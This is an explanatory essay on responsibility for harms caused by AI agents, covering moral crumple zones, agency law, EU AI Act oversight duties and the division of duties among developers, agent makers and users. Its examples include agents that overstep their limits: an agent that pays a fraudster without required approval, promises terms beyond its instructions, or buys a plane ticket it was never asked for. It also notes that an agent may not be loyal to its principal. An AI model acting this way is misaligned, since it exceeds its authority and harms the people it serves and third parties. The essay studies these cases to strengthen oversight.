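3. Therefore, naming the user as supervisor doesn't settle whether she is to blame.

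The first premise goes back at least to Aristotle, who excused people for acting under force or through ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault. That exception is why the premise is worded "able to know" and not "knew". A manager who approves payments without reading the screen doesn't know that an account number has changed, but she could have known.

Evidence supports the second premise. Summer Yue could see what her agent was doing but couldn't stop it in time. A manager whose approval screen shows only a payee and an amount can stop a payment but can't see what is wrong with it. It is uncertain how often users are in either position, and some put themselves there. In most of the reports that Zhong and colleagues traced partly to failed user review, the user had let the agent act without asking.

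A user who could not see or stop an agent's action may still be to blame for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive. A manager who gives an untested agent her bank login may be to blame for that, even if she had no chance to stop the payment. How much she is to blame depends on what she could have known when she made the choice. She would have a much better excuse if the agent's maker had advertised it as safe for paying bills than if the maker had warned her not to use it for payments.

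Someone therefore has to find out what the user could see and do before blaming her. This doesn't clear her or show that the agent's maker is at fault, and sometimes nobody may deserve blame.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The term, which is the subject of her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

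A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard the term can be to apply. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her inattention caused the crash, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators contributed. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have looked up, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that seldom required intervention, which people do badly.

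More reliable agents could put more users in that position. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because the user grows complacent and failures are harder to notice.

### Paying and deserving blame

There are two good objections to excusing the user. First, she chose to delegate the work and benefits from it, so it seems unfair for her to keep the saved time and pass the losses to others. Second, the supplier had no say in the matter and is still waiting for $2,000, even if nobody was to blame.

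Both are good reasons for the manager's firm to pay, but someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. An employer normally has to pay when an employee drives carelessly on a delivery, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised him well. In the invoice example, the firm will usually still owe the supplier, because sending money to a stranger doesn't settle the debt. The firm can owe that money even if the manager did nothing wrong, so it shouldn't treat the payment as evidence against her.

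This reply leaves open whether the firm can pass some of the loss on to the company that made the agent. That company has less reason to fix a bad approval screen if users always bear the whole loss, and users have less reason to read the screen if the company always bears it.

### Agency law and its missing defendant

The law has long dealt with people who act for others. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under her control. Suppose the firm employs a human bookkeeper, and he promises a supplier faster payment in future. US common law gives roughly these answers:

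| The bookkeeper's position | Is the firm bound? | Who has a claim against him? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm had told him he could agree to such terms (actual authority) | Yes | Nobody |
| It hadn't, but its conduct led the supplier reasonably to believe that he could (apparent authority) | Yes | The firm |
| He had neither kind of authority | No, unless the firm later accepts the deal (ratification) | Usually the supplier |

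If an AI agent makes the promise, the last column is empty. Software owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. It also never agreed to act for the firm, as a legal agent must. The supplier or the firm would therefore bear a loss that a human bookkeeper might have had to cover.

Courts can avoid this gap by treating the software as a tool. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

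Treating the agent as a tool gives outsiders somebody to claim against, but it doesn't work well when the agent exceeds its instructions. Agency law distinguishes between acts within and beyond a person's authority, and a tool has no authority to exceed. A court that applied this view strictly might hold the firm to any promise the agent made, however far beyond the manager's instructions. The supplier's reasonable expectations would be a better guide. For example, a supplier who receives an automated promise to pay every future invoice within an hour has good reason to check it.

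The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to identify problems. The agent may have information the principal lacks, it has discretion over how to do the job, and it may not be loyal to her. Employers handle these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these methods may not work well for AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. A bookkeeper may be careful because he wants to keep his job, but software has no clear equivalent of that motive. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to establish liability for what they do.

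Other scholars have proposed making AI agents legal persons and requiring them to carry insurance. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues mention this idea in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, but start from the simpler principle that at least one person, company or other legal entity, and not just the AI system, should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. Insurance wouldn't remove the need to choose that party, since somebody has to pay the premium.

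### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to give human supervisors the means to supervise, but it doesn't determine who compensates the supplier. The supervision duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems and are divided between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

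- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

This list covers both knowledge and control, so Article 14 turns the first premise of the responsibility argument into a design requirement. But its wording best suits systems that recommend decisions, such as credit scoring, where a bank clerk can disregard the score. It suits agents that carry out decisions less well, because the manager can't reverse a letter once a supplier has read it.

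Stopping in a safe state can also be difficult. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent whose user shuts it down while it is arranging a meeting of five people, after it has sent two invitations. They suggest that agents prepare for shutdown, for example with a script that tells the two invitees that the meeting may not happen.

*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, and must suspend its use and report it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 is the Act's clearest protection against moral crumple zones, because a firm would breach it by assigning oversight of a high-risk system to an untrained employee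 who had no power to stop it.

*Article 12*, on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. It doesn't expressly require logs for other systems to name an approver. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient because many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people and systems divide and supervise the work.

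### Which agents the Act covers, and when

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, or because its intended use falls into one of eight areas. *Annex III*, on the same Future of Life Institute site, lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Paying a firm's suppliers isn't among them, so the duties just described don't apply to the manager's invoice agent. Someone who uses an agent only for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer.

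The manager could enter the high-risk category without noticing, for example by asking the same agent to filter job applications, which falls under the employment area. Under Article 25, a firm that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use its provider didn't intend can itself become the provider and take on the heavier duties. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell high-risk systems. This is sensible for providers, but it could leave a small firm with duties it doesn't know about.

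Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company couldn't escape the rules for high-risk systems by adding an approval button or dividing a high-risk job among several agents. Adding a human to the process doesn't change a system's high-risk status, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. If several agents supply data to a system that makes decisions, the whole combination counts as one system, WSGR reports.

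None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules for the eight areas will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

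Much will depend on how authorities test compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The conventional approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested might pass a checklist because it let people refuse any action, but it would have failed an experiment because people approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

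### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and give end users the information and training they need. To make humans accountable, an organisation should choose the important points at which an agent needs human approval.

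The framework covers the invoice agent, which the AI Act's high-risk rules don't. The manager's firm could follow it now by keeping the agent out of the payroll folder and requiring approval before any payment. But a supplier or customer couldn't claim compensation merely because the firm had ignored the framework.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which focuses on making agents secure and able to work together and includes research on agents' identity. In a dispute about responsibility, standards for identity and authorisation could help prove which agent made a payment and who had allowed it to, but they would not provide a rule for settling the dispute.

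### Dividing the duties

Often several parties could have prevented the same harm, so each can blame the others. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, and the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have not given the agent the power to buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

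They propose that the parties agree beforehand on what each should do. After an accident, people can then ask who failed to prevent the harm by departing from the agreed practices. Passi and Singh also want builders and the organisations that use agents to share responsibility, but they emphasise working conditions more.

The word "deployer" causes confusion here. Shavit and colleagues use it for the company that builds and runs the agent, and they would call the manager's firm a user. In the AI Act and in Passi and Singh's primer, the deployer is the manager's firm. The table avoids the word:

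| Party | Shavit and colleagues (2023) | Passi and Singh (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask when unsure and to prefer the least disruptive action | No separate list |
| Company that makes the agent | Limit its actions, require approval for important ones, show users a list of what it did, and let them shut it down | Let users trace each part of a result to the steps behind it, give them usable controls, and show what matters for their task |
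| Organisation that uses the agent | Check that the agent suits the job | Secure access to logs and independent review, and give supervisors time, training and authority |

Shavit and colleagues also propose automatic monitoring and identifiers that trace an agent to its user. One of their rules is that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. In the invoice run, ledger entries could therefore wait for a monthly review, but wire transfers and letters could not.

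The division of responsibility should also depend on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that more may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company.

The economic argument is that each duty should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 firms each use the same agent for thirty invoices a month. If managers spend a minute per invoice comparing account numbers, at $60 an hour, the checks cost $300,000 a month. The agent's maker might be able to build an automatic comparison once for $50,000, so the duty to compare the numbers belongs to the maker. But the manager may be the only one who knows that a supplier phoned yesterday to say it had changed banks, so she should judge any flagged number.

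Shavit and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how far each party will answer for harm that occurs even after people have lost control of an agent. The aim is to give companies and users a reason to keep control while they still have it. This is compatible with the principle that blame requires control if it concerns who pays for the harm, or blame for having allowed the loss of control.

Both proposals have weaknesses. OpenAI makes models and agents, so it has an interest in how duties are assigned. Its paper makes no firm recommendation on how to structure accountability and leaves open when an unintended use makes the user responsible. Passi and Singh's advice comes from fieldwork in scientific settings and suits large institutions better than small firms. They recommend that organisations demand access to incident logs as a condition of adopting an agent. A university might get this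 access, but a firm with thirty suppliers will probably have to accept the standard terms.

Passi and Singh's most useful recommendation for any firm, and one that costs little, is to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, inspect its records and challenge its results, and to make this part of those people's jobs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies a similar principle inside the companies that develop them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must give the people responsible for severe, large-scale risks enough staff, money, information and computing power.

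### One wrong payment

Suppose a fraudster sends the firm an invoice that looks like a supplier's but has his own account number on it, and the agent pays him $2,000. He is the most to blame, but he has probably disappeared. The firm still has to pay the supplier, and payment law determines whether its bank must help. Whether the manager deserves blame depends on what she could see and do:

| What happened | The manager's share of the blame | Who else may be at fault |
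|---|---|---|
| The screen warned her that the number was new, and she approved the payment | Large | Her employer, if it gave her no time to check |
| The screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount | Small | The company that designed the screen |
| The warning was in one of 180 requests that day | Moderate or small | Whoever set the harness to ask about every call |
| She had turned approvals off despite a clear warning | Large, but for turning them off | Her employer, if it allowed this for payments |
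| She had set the harness to ask, and it paid without asking | None | The company that made the harness |

The model's developer may share the fault in every case, because the agent trusted the number on the invoice over the one in the ledger without asking. How serious that fault is depends on what the developer led people to expect.

An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the log records what the screen displayed and the settings at the time. Without that record, the manager would probably get the blame, so she has a personal as well as a professional interest in a better log.

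The firm can settle much of this before the next run. It can put in writing that the manager checks any account number the harness flags, that she has an hour for the monthly batch, and that she may stop the run without asking anyone. It can also ask the agent's maker to keep the run's records for at least six months, borrowing the AI Act's minimum, and to accept part of the loss if the harness pays without a required approval. If the maker refuses, the firm should assume it will bear any loss itself and limit the agent's total payments to an amount the firm can afford to lose.
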